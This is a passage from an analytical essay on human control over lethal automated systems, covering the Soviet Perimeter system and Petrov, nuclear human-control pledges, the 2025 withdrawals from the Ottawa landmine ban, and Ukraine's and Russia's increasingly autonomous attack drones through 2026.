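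Podvig considers the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war an exaggeration. At least two more command centres stood between Petrov's bunker and the General Staff, and there is no evidence that any of them was ready to treat the alarm as real. The leaders would probably have done no more than send the preliminary command and wait for explosions, which would never have come. But Petrov could not have known that his superiors would reach the same conclusion, and he was right to contradict the computer.

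The incident shows that a person can use knowledge that a warning program lacks, such as a sense of how a real war would probably begin. It gives little evidence of how often people would make such a decision correctly. An error in the mid-1970s gives slightly better evidence, because it tested about thirty command centres at once. A technical fault sent all of them an order to go on combat alert. Nearly all recognised the mistake, but one division obeyed. The order was only for an alert, so obeying it did not bring the division close to launching anything.

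Petrov was also better placed than a Perimeter crew would have been. He had images to compare with the computer's report and superiors he could telephone. The crew in the bunker would have had to judge the sensors' report after losing contact with everyone who might correct it.

### American choices

The United States had the same problem and relied more on giving authority to people in advance. Under instructions approved by Dwight Eisenhower in the late 1950s, certain senior commanders could use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to consult the president or no way to reach him. John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson kept this arrangement. For a time, the instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even a non-nuclear one. Johnson narrowed the instructions in October 1968.

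The U.S. Air Force also kept a general airborne at all times from 1961 to 1990, in a command aircraft known as Looking Glass. It also had command rockets, which Danilevich said the Americans built before the Soviets built theirs. He agreed that the American rockets required somebody to push a button.

Both countries had to choose between two dangers. If only the president can order a launch, killing the president may prevent retaliation, but if many commanders can do so, one of them may launch by mistake. The political scientist Vipin Narang concludes in a 2019 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology that all nuclear states hand over the ability to use their weapons at some point, and that "the question is when". The American instructions relied on senior officers to decide whether the conditions for using nuclear weapons had been met. Perimeter left the decision to junior officers,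 but only after the leaders had activated it and sensors had detected explosions. These conditions were stricter than the American ones, but the officers applying them had less experience and information.

### Perimeter today and the pledges of human control

Russia kept Perimeter after the Cold War. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to modernise it, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on combat duty. Former president Dmitry Medvedev mentioned the Dead Hand in an online threat to Donald Trump in July 2025. It is not publicly known whether Russia has since changed the crew's role.

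Russia's nuclear doctrine now explicitly allows a launch based on warning alone. The 2020 version listed "reliable data" about approaching ballistic missiles as a possible reason to use nuclear weapons, and a 2024 revision extended this to a mass launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks this wording may be partly an attempt to keep enemies uncertain, since the reasons for waiting have not changed.

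In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Peru, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia did not join either statement.

No government is known to have handed the decision to a machine, so these pledges are promises to keep a restraint that the Soviet General Staff had apparently already chosen in the 1980s. Neither pledge provides for inspections, and an inspector would find it hard to tell whether a launch system could run without its crew.

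The American and Chinese statement is also narrower than the 2022 pledge. It covers the decision to launch, while the word "informing" in the pledge also covers the warnings on which leaders would base that decision. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that its assessment is correct. Perimeter with its three officers would comply with the 2024 statement, and so would a president who ordered a launch because warning software had made the kind of mistake that Petrov caught.

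## The ban on anti-personnel mines and the withdrawals of 2025

An anti-personnel mine is simpler than the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which kept a few officers between its sensors and a launch. Once a soldier has buried a mine, nobody decides whether it should explode. It goes off when someone steps on it, whether that is an enemy the same night or a farmer twenty years later.

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The definition depends on how the mine is set off, not on the explosive it contains. A Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, is legal if a soldier watches the ground and decides when to fire it, but illegal if it is set off by a tripwire. The convention does not ban mines that only a vehicle can set off.

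### Why states banned mines

Mines remain dangerous after a war ends. Croatia announced in February 2026 that it had cleared its minefields, 31 years after its war ended. In the mid-1990s the Red Cross estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month around the world, though nobody was counting casualties systematically.

A 1980 international protocol only restricted mines "where feasible". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes this as putting armies' needs before civilians' lives and limbs. In October 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Five years later 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention, which took effect in March 1999.

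Each party to the convention promises "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, according to the treaty text published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service. It must destroy its stocks within four years and clear its mined land within ten, though it can ask for more time to clear the land. A party may not lay mines even if its enemy does. The convention allows no reservations, so no party can add a no-first-use condition like those Britain and France attached to the Geneva Protocol on gas.

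By late 2025 the parties had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to *Landmine Monitor 2025*, ICBL-CMC's annual survey. More than 50 countries had once made anti-personnel mines. The survey still listed 12 as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be actively making or developing them. The ban also influenced countries that never joined. The United States, for example, stopped making mines and, apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, stopped using them.

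The treaty has done less to end the casualties. Records since 1999 list 165,724 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives, or about 6,400 a year, as Common Dreams reported in December 2025. The total for 2025 was 6,929, the highest since 2020, and 84 percent were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Myanmar, which had not joined the treaty and where both sides in a civil war lay mines, had 1,891 casualties. Syria, also outside the treaty, had 1,602, over 50 percent more than the year before, because people were returning home after the fall of the Assad government.

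Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the 2025 total partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. New use clearly contributed, especially in Myanmar. The European withdrawals can have contributed almost nothing directly, because the first did not take legal effect until 27 December.

### The five withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the convention. They wrote that military threats to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased", and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, announced on 1 April that his government would prepare to leave too. Latvia's parliament voted first, in mid-April, according to Counter-IED Report's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move to exit landmine ban*. The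 other four parliaments followed by the summer, all with large majorities, including 157 to 18 in Finland.

| State | Joined the convention | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

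Lithuania had already left the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small bomblets. Bomblets that fail to explode lie on the ground much as mines do. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the treaty in July 2024, again because of Russia, and on 6 March 2025 the country became the first to withdraw. Its defence minister joined the statement on mines twelve days later.

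All five governments cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the invasion alone does not explain the timing. In June 2022, more than three months after the invasion began, the Finnish Defence Forces said they did not see mines as "a critical and necessary capability". Latvia's armed forces studied withdrawal in January 2024 and advised against it. In October 2024 Finland and its Nordic neighbours urged every country to join the convention without delay. That December the commander of Estonia's forces, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that "there is currently no need for us to withdraw", but three months later the country's defence minister recommended withdrawal.

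*Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by Sweden's defence research institute, FOI, examines why Finland changed its position. It gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, drawn from the war in Ukraine, but also lists political changes in Finland and the United States, and Finland's demographic and economic circumstances. The American change fits the timing best, since Donald Trump returned to office two months before the joint statement. Small countries that doubt an ally will come quickly also have more reason to want weapons they can use alone. But armies take time to absorb lessons from another country's war, so the timing doesn't show which factor mattered more.

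### The military argument and the replies to it

Finland has fewer than six million people and a border with Russia about 1,340 kilometres long, so it cannot post infantry along the whole border. Anti-personnel mines can slow attackers on foot, push them onto ground that artillery covers, and make it dangerous to lift anti-tank mines by hand. They are also cheap and need no crew. Minefields helped Russia stall Ukraine's counter-offensive in the summer of 2023, which made it harder to argue that mines were obsolete.

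Leonīds Kalniņš, then commander of Latvia's forces, made the best case against bringing back anti-personnel mines. In January 2024 he told Latvian television that mines were only a small addition to other obstacles and did little against mechanised infantry and heavily armed units. He added that watching minefields around the clock in peacetime would take many soldiers, and that more modern weapons could have the same effect or a stronger one.

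The fighting in Ukraine has weakened the second of these arguments, because Russia often attacks there with small groups on foot. The last one is harder to dismiss, since the Finnish forces said in 2022 that they had adapted to doing without anti-personnel mines. Neither the joint statement nor Orpo's announcement explained why the alternatives were no longer good enough. Finland completed an official review in March 2025 but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning on this point.

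Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, warned in June 2025 that the global consensus against mines was "starting to fracture". She also rejected the idea that mines designed to destroy or disable themselves after a set time are "safe". A working timer shortens the danger, but while the mine is active, it cannot distinguish a soldier from a child any better than an older mine can.

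At least 22 parties, along with the group of African states, expressed concern or regret about the withdrawals. The African group argued that they would undermine confidence in the treaty everywhere. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity MAG, reports that clearance teams destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines worldwide in 2025. At that rate, a million newly laid mines would take almost nine years to remove, even if nobody laid any more elsewhere.

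These replies are strongest on what happens after a war. They are less convincing to a government that expects to lose the war without mines. If Finland or Poland laid mines on its own soil, the civilian harm would fall mainly on its own people, so the weight these governments give to later harm, w in the inequality, should be close to 1. That is a reason to take their judgment more seriously than that of a state whose weapon endangers mainly foreigners. This reason doesn't extend to the harm from weakening the ban, because the next government to lay mines may cite Finland's example, and those mines would harm people outside Finland.

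### The withdrawal clause and Ukraine's "suspension"

Article 20 of the convention lets a party leave after giving six months' notice and explaining its reasons in full. If the party is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. This rule guards against time inconsistency by preventing a state from dropping its promise during a war, when it most wants to.

Ukraine, already at war, notified the UN on 18 July 2025 that it was suspending the convention's operation until the war ended. It had joined the convention in 2005 and missed its 2010 deadline for destroying the mines it inherited from the Soviet Union. Russia, which never joined, has mined large areas of Ukraine since 2022, causing thousands of casualties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025).

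By then Ukraine had probably already broken the ban. In November 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, despite the American policy of June 2022 against exporting them. Ukraine reported in April 2025 that it produced none. But ICBL-CMC found social media posts by Ukrainian groups that were making mines for drones to drop. One group was raising money to make 10,000 from 3D-printed parts, without self-destruct mechanisms. ICBL-CMC also found growing signs that Ukraine was using anti-personnel mines, but could not establish the scale.

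Ukraine's legal argument is based on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in some cases lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances" that it did not foresee. Ukraine says that it signed the mine ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and that Russia's invasion removed that basis.

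Critics answer first that the mine ban was made for wartime. It applies "under any circumstances", with no reservations and no withdrawal during a war, so it binds a state even in a war that another state started. Ukraine may not have foreseen an invasion on this scale, but it knew when it joined that the treaty would bind it in any conflict. This seems decisive, because war can hardly be an unforeseen change of circumstances under a treaty that has a rule for parties at war.

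The critics' second, weaker argument is that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention stops states from relying on Article 62 during armed conflict. But Article 73 provides that the Convention does not "prejudge" questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities, which leaves them to other rules of international law.

Several states sent the UN formal objections to Ukraine's suspension of the convention. When the parties met in Geneva in December 2025, they declared that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation", as Abramson reported in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Ukraine did not attend. The parties invited it to "further engage" and imposed no penalty. They also expressed "regret" over the five lawful withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this too mild.

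Ukraine's moral case for abandoning the ban is stronger than its legal one. It is fighting an invader that denies its right to exist, which puts it closer to Walzer's supreme emergency than any of the five countries that withdrew. But Walzer also requires that a country have no other means of resisting, and Ukraine has many other weapons. Its parliament did not have to show that mines would prevent defeat.

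### Production and stockpiles in 2026

In October 2026 Finland announced the largest known order. Its forces plan to buy a million anti-personnel mines for about €100 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026), which cites the Finnish broadcaster Yle. Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026) reports that the mines will be made in Finland. Poland also plans to manufacture mines, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) puts the two countries' combined plans in the millions. Lithuania said in 2025 that it would start production, while Estonia and Latvia spoke of acquiring new stocks.

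Finland says it "remains committed to the humanitarian objectives" of the convention. A 1996 protocol on mines, which still binds all five countries, is more specific and requires armies to record their minefields. Mines without a self-destruct mechanism must lie inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers watch, and the army must clear them before it leaves. But an army that loses the area to an enemy attack no longer has to mark, fence, watch or clear it if the attack makes that impossible. The exception is reasonable, since a retreating army cannot maintain fences behind enemy lines, but it applies in the situation for which these countries are buying mines.

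Writing for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argues in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades* that the purchase endangers civilians and weakens international protections. The mines also create a practical problem for Finland's ally Sweden, which is still a party to the ban and interprets it strictly. Swedish soldiers may not take part in planning or operations involving Finnish mines, even in a joint NATO force. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026) reports that this creates legal risks for Swedish personnel. Leaving the ban therefore has drawbacks for Finland, though evidently not serious enough to change its mind.

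The United States has also loosened its rules. On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled the 2022 policy, which had limited American use of mines to the Korean peninsula. Commanders will be able to decide where and when to use mines with a limited life.

### Leaving before a war

After the five withdrawals and Lebanon's accession, 162 countries remained in the convention in November 2026. The five states left when they felt exposed, but other members have stayed despite threats. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed. Colombia and Nigeria have stayed while armed groups laid mines on their territory, although those groups did not threaten to conquer the whole of either country. Two of the five that left, Finland and Poland, had joined only in 2012, so they had not kept the ban for decades.

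When Orpo announced the withdrawal, he said that "Finland is not currently facing an immediate military threat". Under Article 20, this was a reason to leave. The article holds members to their promise during a war, which gives members that fear a war a reason to leave before it starts. Suppose a government sees a one in ten chance of war in the coming years, and expects that in such a war mines would prevent losses of 10 and cause later harm of 8. Being able to use them is then worth 0.1 × (10 − 8) = 0.2 today. If the treaty let members leave when war broke out, and mines were quick to obtain, the government could wait and lose nothing. Because the treaty does not allow this, the government should leave now if the diplomatic harm is below 0.2.

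Destroying the stockpiles also created a delay. Finland finished destroying about a million mines in 2015, and it expects its new mine capability to be fully ready only at the end of 2027, more than two and a half years after Orpo's announcement. The delay is a restraint, because a government that panics cannot get the weapon quickly. It also means that a government has to act on a forecast, long before anyone can know whether the threat is real. Nobody can yet say whether Russia would have attacked any of these five countries, or whether mines would have made a difference.

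Anti-personnel mines are easier to give up than most weapons. Stockpiled mines can be destroyed, as Finland's were before, and only laid mines create the long-term danger. Ukraine's suspension was legally flawed, but it came with criteria for deciding when the war has ended and the ban applies again. The five lawful withdrawals have no end date, and each country would need a new political decision to rejoin.

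## Ukraine's self-guiding attack drones, 2022 to 2026

Pilots have flown most small attack drones in Ukraine by radio, watching video from the drone's camera and sending back steering commands. If the enemy jams these signals, the drone often misses or crashes. Ukrainian companies responded with software that completes the flight without the pilot. Each new piece of software solved a practical problem and left the pilot with slightly less to do, so Ukraine never had to make one large decision in favour of autonomous weapons.

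### How jamming handed the final approach to software

A jammer drowns out a pilot's commands by broadcasting a powerful signal on the frequencies the drone uses. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, interviewed dozens of officers, officials and manufacturers about the problem. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes two kinds of Russian jammer. Large ones with their own generators cover wide areas, while portable ones protect a single tank or gun out to a range of about 200 to 300 metres. A pilot attacking a target with a portable jammer loses control during the final approach, when steering matters most.

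Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its attack without a radio link. The pilot finds a target on the video and marks it while the drone is still outside the jammed area. The software then tracks the marked object from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. In the version made by Yaroslav Azhnyuk's company, The Fourth Law, the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target, and the software takes over.

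Enemy jamming made terminal guidance urgent, but armies would still want it if that jamming stopped. Video can reach pilots two or three seconds late, which makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit. Hills and buildings block radio signals. Ukraine's own jammers also often interfere with its drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded the country's drone forces.

A person chooses the target of a drone with terminal guidance, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon. The pilot can still make small corrections while the radio link lasts, but if it fails, nobody can call off the attack when a civilian walks up to the target. Artillery crews have the same problem once they have fired a shell, so the moral question was not entirely new. The important change was technical, since Ukraine now had drones that could finish an attack without any human contact.

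### The arithmetic of a hit

Frontline pilots told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time. CSIS also found that hitting one target used to take eight or nine drones. If each drone succeeds with probability p, a unit that keeps sending drones until one hits needs 1/p drones on average, so an average of 8.5 implies a success rate of about 12 percent, which is consistent with the pilots' estimate. Software that makes each drone four times as likely to succeed raises the rate to about 47 percent and cuts the average to about two drones.

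CSIS's figures for the improvement are not quite consistent. Its summary puts the gain at three to four times, but also gives success rates that rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, a fivefold gain between the midpoints. CSIS's estimate that a target now takes one or two drones fits either figure.

| Success rate per drone | Average drones per hit | Drones needed for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
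| 12% (ordinary mission) | 8.5 | 19 |
| 40% (highly skilled pilot) | 2.5 | 5 |
| 47% (fourfold gain) | 2.1 | 4 |
| 75% (middle of CSIS's range with software) | 1.3 | 2 |

The low starting figure comes from pilots, who had little reason to make themselves look bad. The figure of 70 to 80 percent deserves more caution because it comes from interviews, some of them with people who sell the software. The figures for particular products come from their makers. The Fourth Law, for example, gave CSIS a price of $50 to $100 for its guidance module. ZIR System said its module could lock on to a target from a kilometre away and hit vehicles moving at 64 kilometres an hour.

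The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, so raising their rate to 75 percent would roughly double it. Novices gain much more, and CSIS found that they can learn to use self-guiding drones in half an hour to a day. For an army with fewer people than its enemy, making novices effective this quickly may matter more than saving drones.

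The software is cheap relative to these gains. Suppose a drone costs c and has a success rate of p, and adding a module that costs m multiplies that rate by k. The cost per hit changes from c/p to (c + m)/(k · p), so the module saves money as long as m is less than (k − 1) · c. With a fourfold gain, the module saves money if it costs less than three times as much as the drone. If a drone cost $500 and the module $100, that gain would cut the cost per hit from $4,250 to $1,275.

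This arithmetic treats each attempt as independent, but under jamming the attempts are linked. A portable jammer that defeats the first drone will probably defeat the next seven, so the choice at a jammed target may be between using the software and not hitting it. However, needing fewer drones per hit does not necessarily lower Ukraine's chance of losing the war. Russia can also adopt the software, which would remove much of Ukraine's advantage while the long-term danger remained.

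### From guidance to target recognition

The Fourth Law gave CSIS a five-stage plan that CSIS considers typical of Ukrainian companies. The first stage was terminal guidance. In the second, the drone drops a bomb and flies home instead of crashing into the target. In the third, software finds targets itself. The fourth adds navigation without satellite signals, and the fifth adds automatic take-off and landing. After the fifth stage, a pilot would mark a point on a map and the drone would do everything else in radio silence.

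Only the third stage changes who chooses the target. Even then, the software may only draw boxes around possible targets and wait for the pilot to pick one. But a drone that can find a vehicle, track it and fly into it already has all the parts of an autonomous weapon, and whether it waits for a person may depend on a setting.

Recognition software identifies objects by patterns learned from labelled pictures. CSIS reports that the distance at which it can recognise a target in combat has grown from 300 metres to an average of about a kilometre. ZIR's program distinguishes tanks, artillery, trucks, infantry, minivans and civilian cars, among other things. These categories do not settle whether an attack would be lawful, since a minivan may carry ammunition or a family, and a soldier's shape does not reveal whether he is wounded or trying to surrender. The CSIS study opens by quoting a Russian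 prisoner who saw only drones until he gave himself up.

Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake guns as decoys and keep changing their camouflage, so companies have to retrain their software on new pictures from the front.

CSIS concluded that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in 2024. That December, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines by remote control. Ukraine also began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions that year, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it built.

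By August 2026 the software was much more common. *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою*, a Ukrainian news report from For-UA, said that more than 200 companies were developing or making drones with AI, and that the state's online marketplace for military units offered 46 such products. The defence ministry said it aimed to put machine vision and AI on every drone at the front. *Сили оборони вже мають понад 70 систем з АІ і компʼютерним зором*, in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, reported that the armed forces were using more than 70 AI and machine-vision systems to hit targets.

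### What the builders said and did

The American journalist C. J. Chivers spent 18 months reporting on these weapons for the New York Times from front lines, test ranges and workshops. The newspaper published his work at the end of 2025. According to Newser's summary, *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), he described an arms industry in which officials, programmers and investors try out new systems in battle. Nazar Bigun, the head of NORDA Dynamics, told him, "I think we created the monster."

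Bigun has kept building, and his comparison of drone swarms to a new nuclear weapon suggests a reason. If the first side to get such a weapon will have a decisive advantage, a Ukrainian company that stops because the weapon is dangerous may let Russia get it first. Frisch and Peierls reasoned similarly about a German bomb in 1940, but they wrote down their worry about killing civilians before anyone had built anything. Bigun was describing something that already existed, so his remark shows that he overrode his doubts afterwards, but not that he had weighed them when he started.

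Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, entered the same market through his company Swift Beat, which makes a drone called the Bumblebee. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, put the kill rate of Schmidt's AI drones at 70 percent, the bottom of CSIS's range for drones with such software. Other foreign companies have mostly supplied reconnaissance drones. The German company Quantum Systems has more than 500 in service in Ukraine, and the American company Skydio has shipped about 1,000.

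Quantum Systems told CSIS that it was investing heavily in autonomy but that final decisions should remain under direct human control, even as the technology advances. This public limit is easier for Quantum Systems to keep than it would be for many Ukrainian companies, because its drones find targets for other weapons rather than attacking them.

Some of those involved see no real dilemma. Azhnyuk, who compared worries about new weapons to worries about fire and steel, told CSIS that he aimed to let drones operate fully autonomously. Others consider the debate a luxury for countries at peace, according to UNITED24 Media. They have a serious moral argument. Ukraine faces an invader with a much larger population, and its army wants machines to replace soldiers in direct combat, a goal CSIS calls "an existential necessity". A robot that clears a mine or attacks a trench may save the person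 who would otherwise have done it.

This argument is very strong for terminal guidance but much weaker for drones that choose their own targets. A pilot who approves an attack from a bunker is already out of the trench, so removing the need for approval does not save another infantryman. It does allow drones to attack when the pilot has no radio link, or to attack more targets than the available pilots could look at. These are real military benefits, and the case for autonomous targeting has to rest on them, not on all the lives saved by robots in general.

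### The reported test near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy that fully autonomous drones had killed people in Ukraine two years earlier. In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, Craig S. Smith describes Kokhanovskyy as a professional gamer and wealthy games entrepreneur who now has a drone company.

By his account, ten quadcopters took off in mid-2024 towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. They then switched to what he called "Terminator Mode", in which software searched a defined area and attacked whatever it found. The drones sent back no video and nobody could recall them. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of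 soldiers" and "one truck", according to UNITED24 Media.

If this is accurate, the quadcopters were fully autonomous weapons, because a person chose the area and the time but no one selected the soldiers or the truck as targets.

The evidence is thin. Kokhanovskyy is the only named witness, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed his account. The inspection flights could show that the soldiers and the truck had been hit, but another weapon could have hit them, since this was one of the most heavily contested parts of the front. The drones had no video link, so their cameras left no recording of the attack. Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, points out in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that such weapons may leave few operator logs or video feeds to examine. Claims about their use are therefore hard to prove or disprove.

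Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in being known for advanced drones. But the story describes a practice that his government officially rejects, so it is not an obvious advertisement.

As others repeated the story, they tended to leave out the doubts. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the test "the first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat, though nobody had confirmed it. This matters for more than historical accuracy, because governments do not need proof before they react. Mako expects states to adapt to the possibility that such weapons are in use, much as American officials did during the missile gap.

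Kokhanovskyy said that his company had not repeated the test. Tom's Hardware reports that one academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown that keeping people involved was militarily more effective. The reported result is compatible with this. If one drone hit each soldier and one hit the truck, about three of the ten hit something, far below the success rate CSIS gives for drones whose pilots choose the target. But some of the drones may have found nothing to attack. The company may also have held back because the ministry bars such attacks, or because a weapon that attacks everything it sees endangers Ukrainian soldiers. Each of these explanations has at most indirect support.

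Kokhanovskyy is still pursuing autonomy, and Small Wars Journal reports that he is now building a battery of 64 drones that intercept other aircraft, with a person involved only at the last step. Interceptors are the drones most likely to lose human approval first. They have very little time to react, and a mistake usually does less harm than it would in an attack on a trench, because an attack drone has no one on board. UNITED24 Media reports that interceptors already make nearly 30 percent of Ukraine's aerial kills, and that their success rate can reach 95 percent with help from AI. An army that comes to trust software against drones may find it easier to trust similar software against vehicles, and then people.

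### Human approval in the rules and in practice

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous attacks and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages, UNITED24 Media reports. Ukraine has also supported United Nations resolutions that stress the human role in the use of force. The ministry opened an AI centre, A1, in March 2026, and LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* ("The question is not how to reach 100 percent autonomy", 2026) describes its approach as keeping a human in the loop.

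The rule's scope is unclear. The ministry probably requires a person to confirm the target but then lets software fly the drone to it. Mako describes the rule as a ban on using AI in the final stage of interception, but read literally, that would outlaw terminal guidance, which Ukraine buys in large numbers. Neither Ukrainian law nor official policy defined autonomy or autonomous weapons when CSIS studied them, and UNITED24 Media found in August 2026 that Ukraine still had no official framework for AI-driven weapons. According to Tom's Hardware, officials have also been discussing with companies whether to relax the rule.

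Jamming makes the rule harder to keep. If software finds a tank while the pilot has no radio link, the drone must let the tank go, even though it could attack. The rule therefore prevents the most Ukrainian attacks where Russian jamming is most effective. Terminal guidance avoids this conflict only when the pilot can see and mark the target before the link fails.

Andrew Hoskins, the Edinburgh scholar who predicted that states in danger will use whatever means they can, considers human approval an illusion. He calls the case for it "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the software's speed and authority. Operators who correctly disagree with the software gain little, since the system doesn't change, whereas correctly agreeing with it pleases everyone.

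Some of the evidence supports him. In October 2026 Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* quoted an enthusiastic description of the new software, which said that the AI detects a target from a kilometre away and puts a square around it, when a person may not see the target at all. If attacks begin this way, the pilot's approval adds little, because the pilot cannot tell what is inside the square.

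Hoskins's conclusion is too sweeping, though. Stanislav Petrov rejected a computer's warning in 1983 under far greater pressure. The objection also doesn't apply to pilots who find the target themselves and use software only for the approach. Even a poor human check has some value, since it limits the number of attacks to what people can approve and leaves someone who can be held responsible. Data on how often Ukrainian operators reject the software's suggestions would be good evidence, but no figures are public.

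The headline of the Radio Svoboda article translates as "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator". This could mean either that no person approved the attack or that no person steered the drone. The description of the square around the target fits the second meaning at least as well. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, had reported in September that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator.

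Manufacturers made a similar but more limited claim in October. RBC-Ukraine's *Рік до війни без людей?* (2026) cites an association of Ukrainian arms makers as saying that in most combat systems the software detects and calculates, while a commander or operator decides whether to fire. That falls short of a rule that a person must decide on every attack. In the same article, Serhii Honcharov, who heads another industry association, says the battlefield can change greatly in three months. A defence ministry would struggle to revise its rules that quickly.

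On 23 September 2026, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said there was a real possibility that AI as well as people would be making decisions on the battlefield the following year, RBC-Ukraine reported. He concluded that the war had to end before then, but he did not say that Ukraine would refrain from using AI this way if the war continued. His defence ministry wants AI on every drone at the front. The UN talks in Geneva have produced no binding rule, so the only restraint on Ukraine is one it can change by itself.

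### Russian drones that choose targets

On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. It crashed into a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this and several other attacks, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. The New York Times published their findings on 24 August, and *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), in the Norwegian technology magazine Tu.no, summarises them.

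This evidence is better than that for the Chasiv Yar test, because the investigators had physical wreckage from more than one attack. But they work for one side in the war. A recovered computer can show that a drone was able to choose a target, but it is harder to show that nobody had chosen the petrol station before launch. Headlines again went further than the claim. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), on the news site Semafor, treats full autonomy as established, while the Norwegian headline attributes the claim to Ukraine.

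If the investigators are right, then in the clearest known case of an autonomous drone killing people, the drone apparently failed to reach its target, hit a wall and killed three civilians. A human pilot could have hit the same wall, but the pilot's commander could then have asked the pilot what happened.

The drone ran on a small Nvidia computer. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, as Ruberry notes. Nvidia's small computers also process images aboard the Vector reconnaissance drones that Quantum Systems supplies to Ukraine. Both sides have thus built their systems from similar commercial parts, and neither depends on secret technology.

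This gives Ukraine a stronger case than the Manhattan Project had. The American physicists feared a German bomb programme that had already stopped, whereas Russia is attacking Ukraine now and appears to be developing self-guiding drones of its own. But Russian engineers can also say that Ukraine will build them regardless. Each army's progress also makes autonomy more valuable to the other, because better jamming makes radio links less reliable, and better self-guidance reduces the effect of jamming.

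McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. The evidence so far suggests only that these incentives have removed people from the final approach and much of the search. People still approve most Ukrainian attacks, perhaps partly because the software is still unreliable. If so, human approval will be hardest to defend when the software improves, and nobody will be able to tell beforehand how much of the present restraint comes from principle.

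### Whether the software could be withdrawn

Inspectors can count mines, and a country that has destroyed its stock, as Finland once did, needs years to replace it. But a government that deletes its copy of a computer program cannot know how many others exist, and anyone who has one can install it on a new drone in far less time than it takes to build a mine factory.

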